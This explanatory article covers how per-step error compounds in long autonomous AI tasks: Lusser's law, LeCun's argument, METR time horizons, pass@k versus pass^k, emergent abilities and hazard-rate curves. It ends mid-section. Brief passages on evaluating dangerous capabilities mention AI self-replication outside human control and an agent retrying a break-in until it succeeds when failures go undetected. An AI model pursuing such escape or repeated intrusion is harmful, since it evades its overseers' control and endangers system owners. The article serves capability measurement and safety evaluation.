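# How step-by-step reliability compounds in long autonomous AI tasks, and whether dangerous autonomy could arrive abruptly

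## What is the compounding argument, and what is a task horizon?

An AI agent is a model, usually a large language model, that pursues a task over many actions, using tools and reading their results. A chatbot can answer a question about flights in one step, but an agent booking a flight has to search, compare fares, check the baggage rules, fill in the passenger's details and pay, and a mistake at almost any of these steps can spoil the booking. The compounding argument is that if a task succeeds only when every step succeeds, the chance of failure grows with each added step, so an agent that rarely makes a mistake at any one step may still fail at most long tasks.

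Suppose the booking takes 20 steps and the agent does each one correctly 95% of the time. Its per-step reliability, p, is 95%, and its error rate, ε, is 5%. The chance that it gets all 20 steps right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the agent can't repair mistakes, this is also its end-to-end success rate, the chance that the traveller gets the right ticket. But an agent that notices a wrong date and corrects it can complete the booking despite a faulty step. Much of the disagreement about the compounding argument is about how often agents do this.

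The size of a step is partly a matter of choice. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) also uses a flight-booking agent as its example, and defines a step as looking up one piece of information and combining it with what the agent already has. A step could also be a single tool call or a single word of output. A value of p means little until the step is defined, because an agent with 95% reliability per tool call is passable, but one with 95% reliability per word is useless.

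### From missiles to language models

Engineers met this problem in hardware long before it appeared in software. A series system works only if all its components work, so if the components fail independently, the system's reliability is the product of their reliabilities. This rule is known as Lusser's law, after the German engineer Robert Lusser. Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, trace the law to the wartime V-1 programme, whose first ten missiles all failed despite the great care taken over the quality of their parts. The *Robert Lusser Collection*, an archive at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, instead links it to Lusser's work in Huntsville after 1953.

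The arithmetic was in use in America before that date. In *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems*, a July 1952 paper for the research organisation RAND, Carhart (1952) calculated that a missile with 50 components in series, each 99% reliable, would work 60% of the time, and one with 300 such components only 5% of the time. Carhart also calculated how reliable each component must be to keep the whole missile's failure rate to 5%. If the missile has five components, each can have a failure rate of 1%, but if it has 50, each can have a failure rate of only 0.1%. The paper's remedies included better parts, simpler designs and redundancy, which doesn't require better parts. Two guidance systems that each work 75% of the time, with one as a backup for the other, would together work 94% of the time.

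Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, applied the same formula to language models. These models are autoregressive, meaning that they write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and use each token they have written as input for the next. If any given token has probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. LeCun made this argument at a public debate at New York University on 24 March 2023 (NYU, *Do language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, 2023) and repeated it in later lectures. In his January 2024 slides, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), he concludes that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed" and that the fault is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

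The formula is Lusser's law with tokens in place of missile parts, and it requires the same conditions. LeCun stated one of them, "assuming independence of errors", in his slides for an NYU seminar, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. Miranda (2026) lists three in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*: the error probability is constant along the output, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. Miranda accepts the algebra but doubts that it describes the systems people run, particularly those that check their work with an outside verifier.

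The numbers give some support to that doubt. Miranda calculates that the chance of a fully correct output falls to one half after about 70 tokens at an error rate of 1% per token, and after about 700 tokens at 0.1%. Language models now write working programs many thousands of tokens long, so either their errors are far rarer than one token in a thousand, or many of the errors are not fatal. A commenter under the forum post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* argued that many are not fatal, because a model that reasons in writing can write a wrong answer, reread it and correct it. The probability of ending up wrong can therefore fall as the text gets longer.

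### One formula, two forecasts

LeCun used the formula to argue that long outputs must fail, but it also supports the opposite expectation. If a job takes 200 steps and errors are never repaired, an agent that is 95% reliable per step completes it about once in 28,000 attempts. At 99% it succeeds 13% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 82% of the time. Long autonomous work looks out of reach at 95%, but going from 99% to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point per step, turns a job the agent usually fails into one it usually completes.

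Sinha and colleagues reach a hopeful conclusion using LeCun's simplifying assumptions that step accuracy is constant and the agent never corrects itself. They calculate how many steps an agent can complete at a given success rate. Once errors are rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles that number. They conclude that short tests can make progress appear to be slowing when the length of tasks agents can complete is still growing fast. A defender of LeCun, quoted in *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, had already found the same relation discouraging, arguing that halving the error rate would be "a truly outstanding feat" and yet it "merely doubles" the length of coherent text.

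The two camps agree on the mathematics but differ on how hard it is to halve the error rate and how often developers will manage to do it. In posts after the debate, reproduced on the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun wrote that training can make e smaller but cannot eliminate the problem. This is true of the formula, since any constant error rate above zero makes failure almost certain on a long enough task. The problem matters much less if the tasks people care about have a finite length and the error rate keeps falling.

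The following sections are about whether compounding makes long autonomy arrive abruptly. On a chart of success against per-step reliability, the 200-step job goes from mostly failing to mostly succeeding within a narrow range just below 100%, so the curve looks like a cliff. But going from 99% to 99.9% means cutting errors tenfold, and the formula doesn't determine whether that takes a week or two years. The speed of the change matters for safety because some dangerous acts are long tasks too. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) mention the autonomous development of biological or nuclear weapons and self-replication outside human control. They also note that many developers have promised to match their safeguards to measured capabilities. If success comes suddenly, a developer could test a model, watch it fail, and have little time to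 prepare before a successor succeeds.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Testing this on real agents requires a measure of task length. The number of steps is a poor measure because two agents may solve the same problem by different routes. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, instead measures a task by how long a human expert needs to complete it. An agent's time horizon is the task length, measured this way, at which it is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%.

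Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One that takes about an hour involves using examples to infer the rules for converting a data file, then writing a program to apply them. Others take a full working day or longer. METR paid skilled professionals, averaging about five years' experience, for timed attempts at most of the tasks, plus bonuses for success and speed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow person distorts less than it would an ordinary average.

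Leaving out failed attempts probably makes the recorded lengths of hard tasks too short, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge, because only the quicker or luckier people may finish them. There is also less evidence for the lengths of the longest tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 revision, enlarged the set to 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest.

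Next, the agent attempts every task several times: about eight in the original study, and six according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts current results. A program scores each attempt, and METR converts the score to success or failure. It then fits a curve to the agent's results:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, and h and β are numbers chosen to fit that agent's record. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability and gives one half at zero. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR takes the 80% horizon to be the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

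Success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer, although the word "horizon" suggests a sharp cutoff. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. With a fivefold gap, an agent that succeeds on 50% of two-hour tasks succeeds on 80% of 24-minute tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks.

This procedure does not assume that errors compound. METR records whether the agent finished the task, regardless of any errors along the way, and Kwa and colleagues note that very few of their tasks penalize a single mistake. Sinha and colleagues also use the term "horizon length", but they mean the number of steps completed without any error. The two measures can differ when an agent corrects its own mistakes.

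The figure measures how difficult a task is, though people often misread it as the length of time an agent can work alone. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon may involve much less than two hours of running time. An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can do a day of anyone's job. The people METR timed came to each task without prior context, like a new hire or a freelancer. One issue from METR's own code took a maintainer 5 minutes and an outside contractor 81. Most jobs also involve other people, and goals that no program can score.

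METR uses "long task" to mean one whose parts depend on each other, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault. It deliberately excludes work like a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row, which it counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times because a thousand people could divide them up. Yet a thousand separate problems that must all come out right would be the purest case of compounding.

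### Repeated attempts: pass@k and pass^k

An agent with a 50% success rate might have an even chance on every task, or it might always solve half the tasks and never solve the others. METR's data lie between these extremes. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

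Programmers who test code-writing models use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits work where a reliable check, such as an automatic test, can pick out the good attempt. *τ-bench* (Yao et al., 2024), a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers, introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts succeed. If an agent solves a given task with probability q, pass@k for that task is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ and pass^k is qᵏ. Testers average either measure over all the tasks.

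An agent with an even chance on every task scores 99.6% on pass@8 and 0.4% on pass^8. An agent with GPT-5's pattern scores about 67% and 33%, if it has even odds on the mixed third of tasks. Both agents succeed half the time on a single attempt. Retrying usually fixes the first agent's failures because they are mostly bad luck, but many of the second agent's failures happen because it cannot do the task.

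A tester does not know q and has to estimate it from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in 6 runs out of 8, Yao and colleagues estimate pass^4 as the share of all possible groups of four runs that contain only successes, which is 15 out of 70, or 21%. They estimate pass@4 as the share of groups with at least one success, which is 100% here because only two runs failed, so every group of four includes a success. Researchers still use the stricter measure, pass^k. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training agents to use tools over long tasks, reports it on τ-bench and on a variant with more varied simulated customers.

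For a harmful task, the right measure depends on what happens when an attempt fails. An agent that breaks into a given system on 5% of independent attempts has a 92% chance of getting in at least once in 50 tries, if nobody stops it from trying again. If the first failed attempt sets off an alarm and locks it out, its chance stays at 5%.

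## How sharply does success rise as steps become more reliable?

If steps are independent and a single error ruins the task, the calculation used for the flight booking gives the end-to-end success rate S for a task of any number of steps, n:

S = pⁿ = (1 − ε)ⁿ ≈ exp(−nε)

The approximation holds because the natural logarithm of 1 − ε is very close to −ε when ε is small. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves that the approximation is always slightly too high, but the difference rarely matters for error rates of 1% or less.

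The product nε is the average number of errors in a full-length attempt, and success depends on almost nothing else. An agent that averages one error per attempt succeeds about 37% of the time, whether it errs on one step in a hundred over 100 steps or on one step in a million over a million steps. For a task of 1,000 steps, the formula gives:

| Per-step reliability (p) | Error rate (ε) | Average errors per attempt | End-to-end success |
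|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.9999 | 0.01% | 0.1 | 90% |

Going from the top row to the bottom one cuts the error rate a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, but raises p by exactly 1% in relative terms, since 0.99 × 1.01 = 0.9999. A 1% relative gain in p multiplies the chance of success by 1.01ⁿ, which is about 1.2 for 20 steps, 2.7 for 100 steps and 21,000 for 1,000 steps. A tiny improvement therefore seems to have an enormous effect when it is measured by p instead of the error rate.

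### From reliability to horizon

Rearranging the formula gives the number of steps an agent can complete at a chosen success rate s. Setting pᴴ equal to s and taking logarithms of both sides yields Proposition 1 of Sinha and colleagues:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a 50% success rate, the horizon H is roughly 0.69 divided by the per-step error rate. An agent with p = 0.999 has a 50% horizon of 693 steps, but its 90% horizon is only 105 steps and its 99% horizon is 10.

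Because the error rate is in the denominator, the same absolute gain in p adds more steps the closer p is to 1. Raising p from 99% to 99.1% lengthens the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 77. Raising p from 99.8% to 99.9%, the same gain, lengthens it from 346 to 693.

Sinha and colleagues also work out what p must do if horizons are to keep doubling at a steady pace, as METR's measurements suggest they do. Let t count the doublings, starting from a 50% horizon of one step. The horizon is then 2ᵗ, and solving for p gives

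p = 2^(−1/2ᵗ)

On this path, p starts at 50% and rises to 71% after one doubling and 84% after two. The tenth doubling takes the horizon from 512 steps to 1,024 but raises p only from 99.86% to 99.93%. On a test of 1,000 single-step questions, that increase amounts to less than one extra correct answer. The path comes from solving the horizon formula for p, so it isn't evidence that horizons will keep doubling.

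### How wide is the cliff?

Success rises very steeply when plotted against p, but more gradually when plotted against the error rate on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold cut takes up the same distance.

To succeed 10% of the time, an agent can average about 2.30 errors per attempt, which is −ln(0.1). To succeed 90% of the time, it can average only about 0.105, which is −ln(0.9). The ratio of the two is about 22, and the number of steps has cancelled out. Going from 10% to 90% success takes a 22-fold fall in the error rate for a task of any appreciable length:

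| Steps | Error rate for 10% success | Error rate for 90% success | Rise in p | Fall in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.6% | 1.05% | 19.5 points | 19.6-fold |
| 100 | 2.28% | 0.105% | 2.17 points | 21.6-fold |
| 1,000 | 0.230% | 0.0105% | 0.22 points | 21.8-fold |
| 10,000 | 0.0230% | 0.00105% | 0.022 points | 21.9-fold |

Each tenfold increase in task length squeezes the rise in success into roughly a tenth of the range of p, which is why longer tasks seem to have sharper thresholds. But the factor by which the error rate must fall hardly changes with length. (It is a little smaller for the ten-step task because the approximation is rougher when errors are common.) The number of steps therefore determines where the threshold lies but has almost no effect on its width on a logarithmic scale of error rate.

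Halving the per-step error rate changes the success rate to its square root. An agent that succeeds 1% of the time would reach 10% after one halving, then 32%, 56%, 75%, 87% and 93% with further halvings. A single halving can add at most 25 percentage points, when success goes from 25% to 50%. A 22-fold fall in the error rate is about four and a half halvings, so somebody who tested agents after each halving would see several intermediate results before success became routine.

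The low end of the curve is harder to observe. An agent that averages ten errors per attempt succeeds about once in 22,000 tries. Halving its error rate raises its success rate to 0.7%, and halving it again raises success to 8%. A tester who makes 20 attempts at each stage would probably see no successes at the first two stages and one or two at the third, even though the error rate halved each time.

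This doesn't guarantee that success will rise gradually over time. If each new model removes a similar share of the remaining errors, the 22-fold reduction in the error rate takes several models. If one change to the model or its tools removes 95% of errors at once, success on a task of any length can go from about 10% to about 90% between one release and the next.

### When steps are unequal, linked or replaceable

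Real tasks mix trivial steps with hard ones. If step i has reliability pᵢ, the chance of success is the product of all the pᵢ, which depends mainly on the sum of the steps' error rates. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 steps each fail once in 10,000 tries and the other 50 each fail once in 50. The agent then completes the task 33% of the time. Halving the error rate on the 950 easy steps would raise this only to 35%, but halving it on the 50 hard ones would raise it to 55%.

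A task can't succeed more often than its least reliable step, so one very unreliable step can keep the success rate low even when all the others are nearly perfect. If an agent gets each of 999 steps right 99.99% of the time but gets the last one right only half the time, it completes the task about 45% of the time. Making the other 999 steps perfect would raise that only to 50%.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) applies this idea to LeCun's argument about tokens. It cites evidence that 5% to 10% of tokens carry the long-range dependencies in a text, and proposes separate error rates for key tokens and the rest. If only the key tokens can ruin an answer, a 10,000-token answer has an effective length of 500 to 1,000 tokens. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet measured both error rates and the number of key tokens on the same benchmark, so the proposal explains why long answers can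 be correct but doesn't predict how often they will be.

The 22-fold result still holds when steps have unequal error rates, as long as those rates all fall in proportion, but it fails when a single step is the bottleneck. If an agent can reliably do everything except get past a login page, for example, its success rate on the whole task roughly equals its success rate on that page. Raising task success from 10% to 90% then requires only a ninefold cut in that step's error rate, from 90% to 10%, and a single new skill could produce that suddenly.

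The formula also assumes that steps succeed or fail independently. In practice, an agent that has understood the task will tend to get most steps right, while one that has misread it will get many wrong. For a given average per-step reliability, this positive correlation raises the chance of a flawless run because it concentrates the errors in fewer attempts. Suppose an agent understands a 1,000-step task in nine attempts out of ten, and then errs on one step in 10,000. In the tenth attempt it misreads the task and errs on about one step in ten. Its average per-step reliability is about 99%, for which the independent formula predicts 0.004% success, but it would succeed 81% of the time.

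Dependence between steps can also lower success, as Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. Success is lowest when errors are spread so evenly that no attempt contains two. The success rate is then 1 minus the sum of the steps' error rates, a lower limit that *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) derives without assuming independence. For 1,000 steps at p = 0.9999, the limit is 90.0%, compared with 90.5% for independent steps, so dependence can lower success only slightly when errors are this rare. At p = 0.999, the limit is zero.

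*Beyond pass@1* (2026) gets the effect of correlated mistakes backwards. It reports 23,392 runs by ten models on tasks of four lengths, and compares the results with a simple baseline in which the success rate on a task four times as long is the short-task rate raised to the fourth power. One model, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 76% of short tasks, which gives a baseline of 33% for long ones, but it succeeded on only 22%. The paper attributes such gaps to positive correlation, since an agent that has made one mistake tends to persist in it. But the baseline already treats the first mistake as fatal, so later mistakes can't by themselves push success below it, though harder steps in the longer tasks could. Such a shortfall is also unusual, since by the same calculation eight of the ten models did better than the baseline on long tasks.

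Correlation of this kind makes success rise less sharply, because attempts with high error rates need larger reductions before they are likely to succeed. If error rates differ between attempts and all fall in proportion, they must fall at least 22-fold to raise the success rate from 10% to 90%. If the rates follow an exponential distribution, with many attempts better than average and a few much worse, they must fall 81-fold.

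Alternative routes to the goal have the opposite effect. Suppose each step has an independent backup, and the agent always knows when to use it. A step fails only if both routes fail, so its error rate drops from ε to ε². With 1,000 steps and a 1% error rate per route, the backup raises the success rate from 0.004% to 90%. It also makes success rise more sharply as the underlying model improves, because a 22-fold fall in ε² requires only a 4.7-fold fall in ε. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) shows that how accurately robots can tell success from failure limits the benefit they get from retrying failed steps.

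The calculation depends heavily on the two routes failing for different reasons. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* proves that positively correlated routes fail together more often than the formula for independent routes predicts, so correlation weakens a backup, although it helps a chain of steps. If the backup fails in one in ten of the cases where the first route fails, instead of one in a hundred, the chance of completing the 1,000-step task falls from 90% to 37%.

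Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Zhou and colleagues injected faults into the messages that AI agents send one another. Teams in which the evidence could travel by another path still completed 53% of tasks, while teams arranged in a line or a hierarchy completed about 3%.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued about sudden improvement before agents could do long tasks. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. The idea worried safety researchers because a dangerous ability might appear the same way.

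Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. Suppose a model has to write a sum of L digits, and the scorer gives credit only if every digit is right. Accuracy is then roughly pᴸ. If the error per token shrinks as a power of the model's size N (its number of parameters), accuracy follows

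accuracy ≈ exp(−L × (N/c)^α)

where c is a constant and α is negative. Counting the wrong digits instead of demanding a perfect answer should make the improvement look smooth.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Performance on the longer answers rose abruptly with model size when only fully correct answers counted, but gradually when the same outputs were scored by the number of wrong tokens. A larger set of test questions showed that even the smallest models got some answers fully right. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one for exact matches and one for multiple-choice answers.

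In the formula above, a longer answer shifts the curve to the right on a logarithmic scale of model size without changing its shape. Going from 10% to 90% accuracy takes about a 22-fold reduction in error whether the answer has two digits or twenty. If error falls with the square root of model size, that requires a model nearly 480 times larger. Such a rise looks sudden mainly when there are few models to plot and the test is too small to distinguish a low success rate from zero, both of which Schaeffer and colleagues name as causes.

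Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is about prediction, and it doesn't make all-or-nothing scoring wrong. For many agent tasks, people care about complete success. A flight booking with 19 correct steps and the wrong date is of little use to a traveller. Complete success can go from rare to common even though the underlying errors decline smoothly, so evaluations should measure those errors as well. Schaeffer and colleagues also say that they do not rule out genuine emergence.

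Later experiments suggest that better scoring removes some jumps but not others. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared their test results with their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On two sets of examination questions and two sets of mathematics problems, models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. The threshold remained on the examination questions even with continuous scores, such as the probability the model gave to the right answer. Once the loss fell below the threshold, performance improved gradually. Such a threshold matters most for a long task if the missing skill is the bottleneck, because success would stay near zero even as every other step improved.

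Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that jumps in performance can also come from random variation between training runs. They trained small models of different sizes hundreds of times to add numbers of up to 35 digits, changing only the random seed between runs of the same size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into one group that mostly succeeded and another that mostly failed, and the split remained when they scored performance on a continuous scale. The share of successful runs grew gradually with model size, but someone who trained only one model of each size would have seen a sudden jump at a size that depended partly on luck.

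Repeating a frontier training run hundreds of times is too expensive, so the developer of a large model sees the result of only one run. A skill could therefore be missing from one model and present in its successor even if the odds of learning it had risen slowly. Zhao and colleagues found the same split between runs that learned a skill and runs that didn't when they retrained a 500-million-parameter language model 80 times to answer multiple-choice questions after resetting part of its network. A model three times larger, given the same mix of training data, learned the question format every time.

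## Does the risk of failure stay constant as tasks get longer?

The formula pⁿ uses the number of steps in a task, but METR measures the length of its tasks in human time. Researchers have therefore tested the compounding argument by asking whether each extra minute of human work adds the same risk of failure.

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long patients live and machines last, provides tools for answering this question. A survival curve shows the chance of lasting to a given time without failing. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next unit of time, given no failure so far. A car battery's hazard rate rises as it wears out, but a radioactive atom's stays the same however old the atom is. For an AI agent, "time" means how long the task would take a human, and the survival curve shows the agent's success rate on tasks of each length.

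### A half-life for AI agents

The simplest possibility is that agents resemble the atom. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that a constant hazard rate explains METR's results. Each agent then has a half-life, T, and its chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

The half-life is the same as the 50% horizon. An agent with a half-life of one hour has about a 1.15% chance of failing in each minute of human work. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so the agent completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks, 6% of four-hour tasks and 0.4% of eight-hour tasks. It succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 19 minutes and 99% of the time on tasks of about 52 seconds.

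This is the compounding formula with minutes in place of steps, so it doesn't require defining a step. An hour's work carries the same risk whether it consists of one 60-minute task or six 10-minute ones. The model also explains why an agent that can do one day's work is less likely to complete two. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks, where failing any one can fail the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from their mistakes.

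Ord drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents. Overall, they fitted about as well as METR's logistic curves, better for some agents and worse for others, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two. He made no formal statistical comparison and called for one. He also checked whether a constant hazard predicts the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, from which a constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which is within the margin of error. But other models' 80% horizons were also shorter than a constant hazard predicts. Kwa and colleagues found that 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% horizons, while a constant hazard would make them only about three times as long.

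The constant-hazard model fitted people less well. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate would fall to about 0.4% on 12-hour tasks, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at repairing earlier mistakes, or that the human curve may decline slowly because it combines people of different ability.

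### A hazard that falls as tasks get longer

Hamilton (2026) tested the constant hazard model against a more flexible curve in a blog post called *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*. The paradox is that a blue whale has a thousand times as many cells as a person but doesn't get cancer a thousand times as often, probably because large animals have evolved better ways to correct errors in their cells. Hamilton asked whether AI agents have similar protection on long tasks.

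He fitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, a standard tool of survival analysis:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

The scale parameter λ stretches or shrinks the curve along the time axis. The shape parameter k determines how the hazard rate changes. When k = 1, the hazard rate is constant, which gives Ord's half-life model. It rises when k is above 1, as it does for parts that wear out, and falls when k is below 1. At k = 0.6, for example, the hazard rate drops by about a quarter each time the task length doubles.

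Hamilton found k below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the most capable models and about 0.37 for people. More capable models did not have a lower k. Newer models improved on older ones almost entirely through the scale parameter, λ, which stretches the curve to longer tasks without changing its shape. After METR released new data in early February, Hamilton reported that GPT-5 and Claude Opus had roughly matched the human λ, but that people still had a lower k.

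In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (4 February 2026), Ord gave up the constant-hazard hypothesis because k was significantly below 1 for every model, with most values near 0.6. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the simpler one it contains.

The difference matters little near the 50% horizon and a great deal away from it. These are the success rates that the formula gives when the 50% horizon is one hour:

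| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Typical AI agent (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% | 94% | 86% |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

Agents therefore do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks beyond their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. The last column also fits the human results that had puzzled Ord. The testers' 50% horizon was an hour and a half, so a twelve-hour task is eight times as long, and a k of 0.37 gives a 22% success rate at that length.

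If k stays the same while λ grows, horizons at every success rate lengthen by the same factor. This agrees with METR's finding that 50% and 80% horizons had doubled at almost the same pace. In the version on the website of the research organisation Forethought, Ord's first paper, *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), infers that the hazard rate must halve whenever horizons double, whatever the shape of the curve. This is true only if the hazard rate is constant. At k = 0.6, halving the hazard rate at every task length makes every horizon about 3.2 times as long, so doubling the horizons requires cutting the hazard rate by only about a third.

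### The 99% horizon

Hamilton also compared the Weibull curve with METR's log-logistic curve, which is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length. Each curve fitted better for seven of the 14 AI models, and a combined analysis slightly favoured METR's. Between 20% and 80% success, the two curves give almost the same horizons.

The Weibull and log-logistic curves differ widely at high success rates. Ord reports that the 99% horizon under the Weibull curve is one twentieth of the horizon under the log-logistic curve, which METR uses. If METR's curve implied that an agent was 99% reliable on ten-minute tasks, the Weibull curve would imply the same reliability only on 30-second tasks. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible a priori, but he concludes that nobody knows which is right.

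METR's tests are also inconclusive. In a March research note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) fitted eleven alternative curves and checked how well each predicted an agent's results on families of tasks left out of the fitting. The Weibull did about as well as METR's standard curve. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best, which is consistent with Hamilton's finding that progress has changed the scale of the curve much more than its shape.

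The same note shows how a few failures on easy tasks can distort the whole curve. METR's curve treats success on very short tasks as nearly certain, but agents occasionally fail them, and the curve can fit these failures only by becoming flatter everywhere. When METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

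In a January note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) estimated that measuring the 99% horizon accurately would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. METR's whole set has 228. The share of mislabelled or broken tasks would also have to be far below 1%, because if broken tasks kept every model at 98%, every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero. Many of the new tasks would have to be very short, which METR says makes them harder to design and harder to time people on. Hamilton thinks that telling the two curves apart at failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 tasks. Until somebody collects such data, any 99% horizon for these agents depends mainly on the choice of curve.

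### Easy and hard tasks in the same curve

Hamilton suggested that the hazard rate falls because people and agents who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later. But METR's data don't follow a run from minute to minute. The hazard rate comes from comparing short tasks with different, longer ones, so it can fall even if no run becomes safer as it goes on.

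Suppose an agent attempts 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, each many hours long. In each hour of work, it has a 10% chance of failing an easy task and a 50% chance of failing a hard one, and these chances never change.

| Hour | Easy tasks left at the start | Hard tasks left at the start | Share that fail during the hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 30% |
| 2 | 90 | 50 | 24% |
| 3 | 81 | 25 | 19% |
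| 4 | 73 | 13 | 16% |

The overall failure rate falls because the hard tasks fail first, which leaves mostly easy ones. The same happens when the tasks have different lengths. If half the tasks of every length are easy, the agent completes 70% of one-hour tasks and 36% of four-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant hazard, a 70% success rate at one hour would mean 24% at four hours.

Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper, which said that some tasks are probably easier than others per minute of human time. The human curve also mixes people of different ability, which by itself would lower k. The figure of 0.37 is therefore weak evidence that people correct their errors better than agents do.

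Errors in the recorded task lengths also flatten the curve. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Some tasks listed at one hour may really take 20 minutes and others three hours, so the success rate at one hour is an average over tasks of very different lengths.

Repeated attempts show that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for AI. GPT-5, for example, got the same result every time on about two thirds of the tasks near its 50% horizon. If it had even odds on each of those tasks, six attempts would all give the same result on only about 3% of them. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern in METR's results for 26 models. If success depended only on the model and task length, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would have been all successes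 or all failures, but 83% were. They also found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were about equally difficult for AI, so longer tasks within that range carried little extra risk of failure.

An agent's average success rate on tasks of a given length can therefore be a poor guide to how likely it is to succeed at any one of them. In the two-group example, the 36% success rate on four-hour tasks is the average of 66% on the easy ones and 6% on the hard ones. To judge whether an agent could carry out a particular dangerous plan, an evaluator would need to know how hard that plan is for AI as well as how long it would take a person.

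### Using repeated runs to test the explanation

The large differences between tasks make the mixture explanation plausible, but they don't prove that the hazard is constant within each task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that we can learn very little about within-task hazards from METR's curves. A mixture of constant hazards can reproduce such a curve exactly whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. A mixture of rising hazards can reproduce the same curve if the tasks differ enough. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards of very different sizes, a Weibull fit gave a k of 0.53, lower than Hamilton's range for the most capable models.

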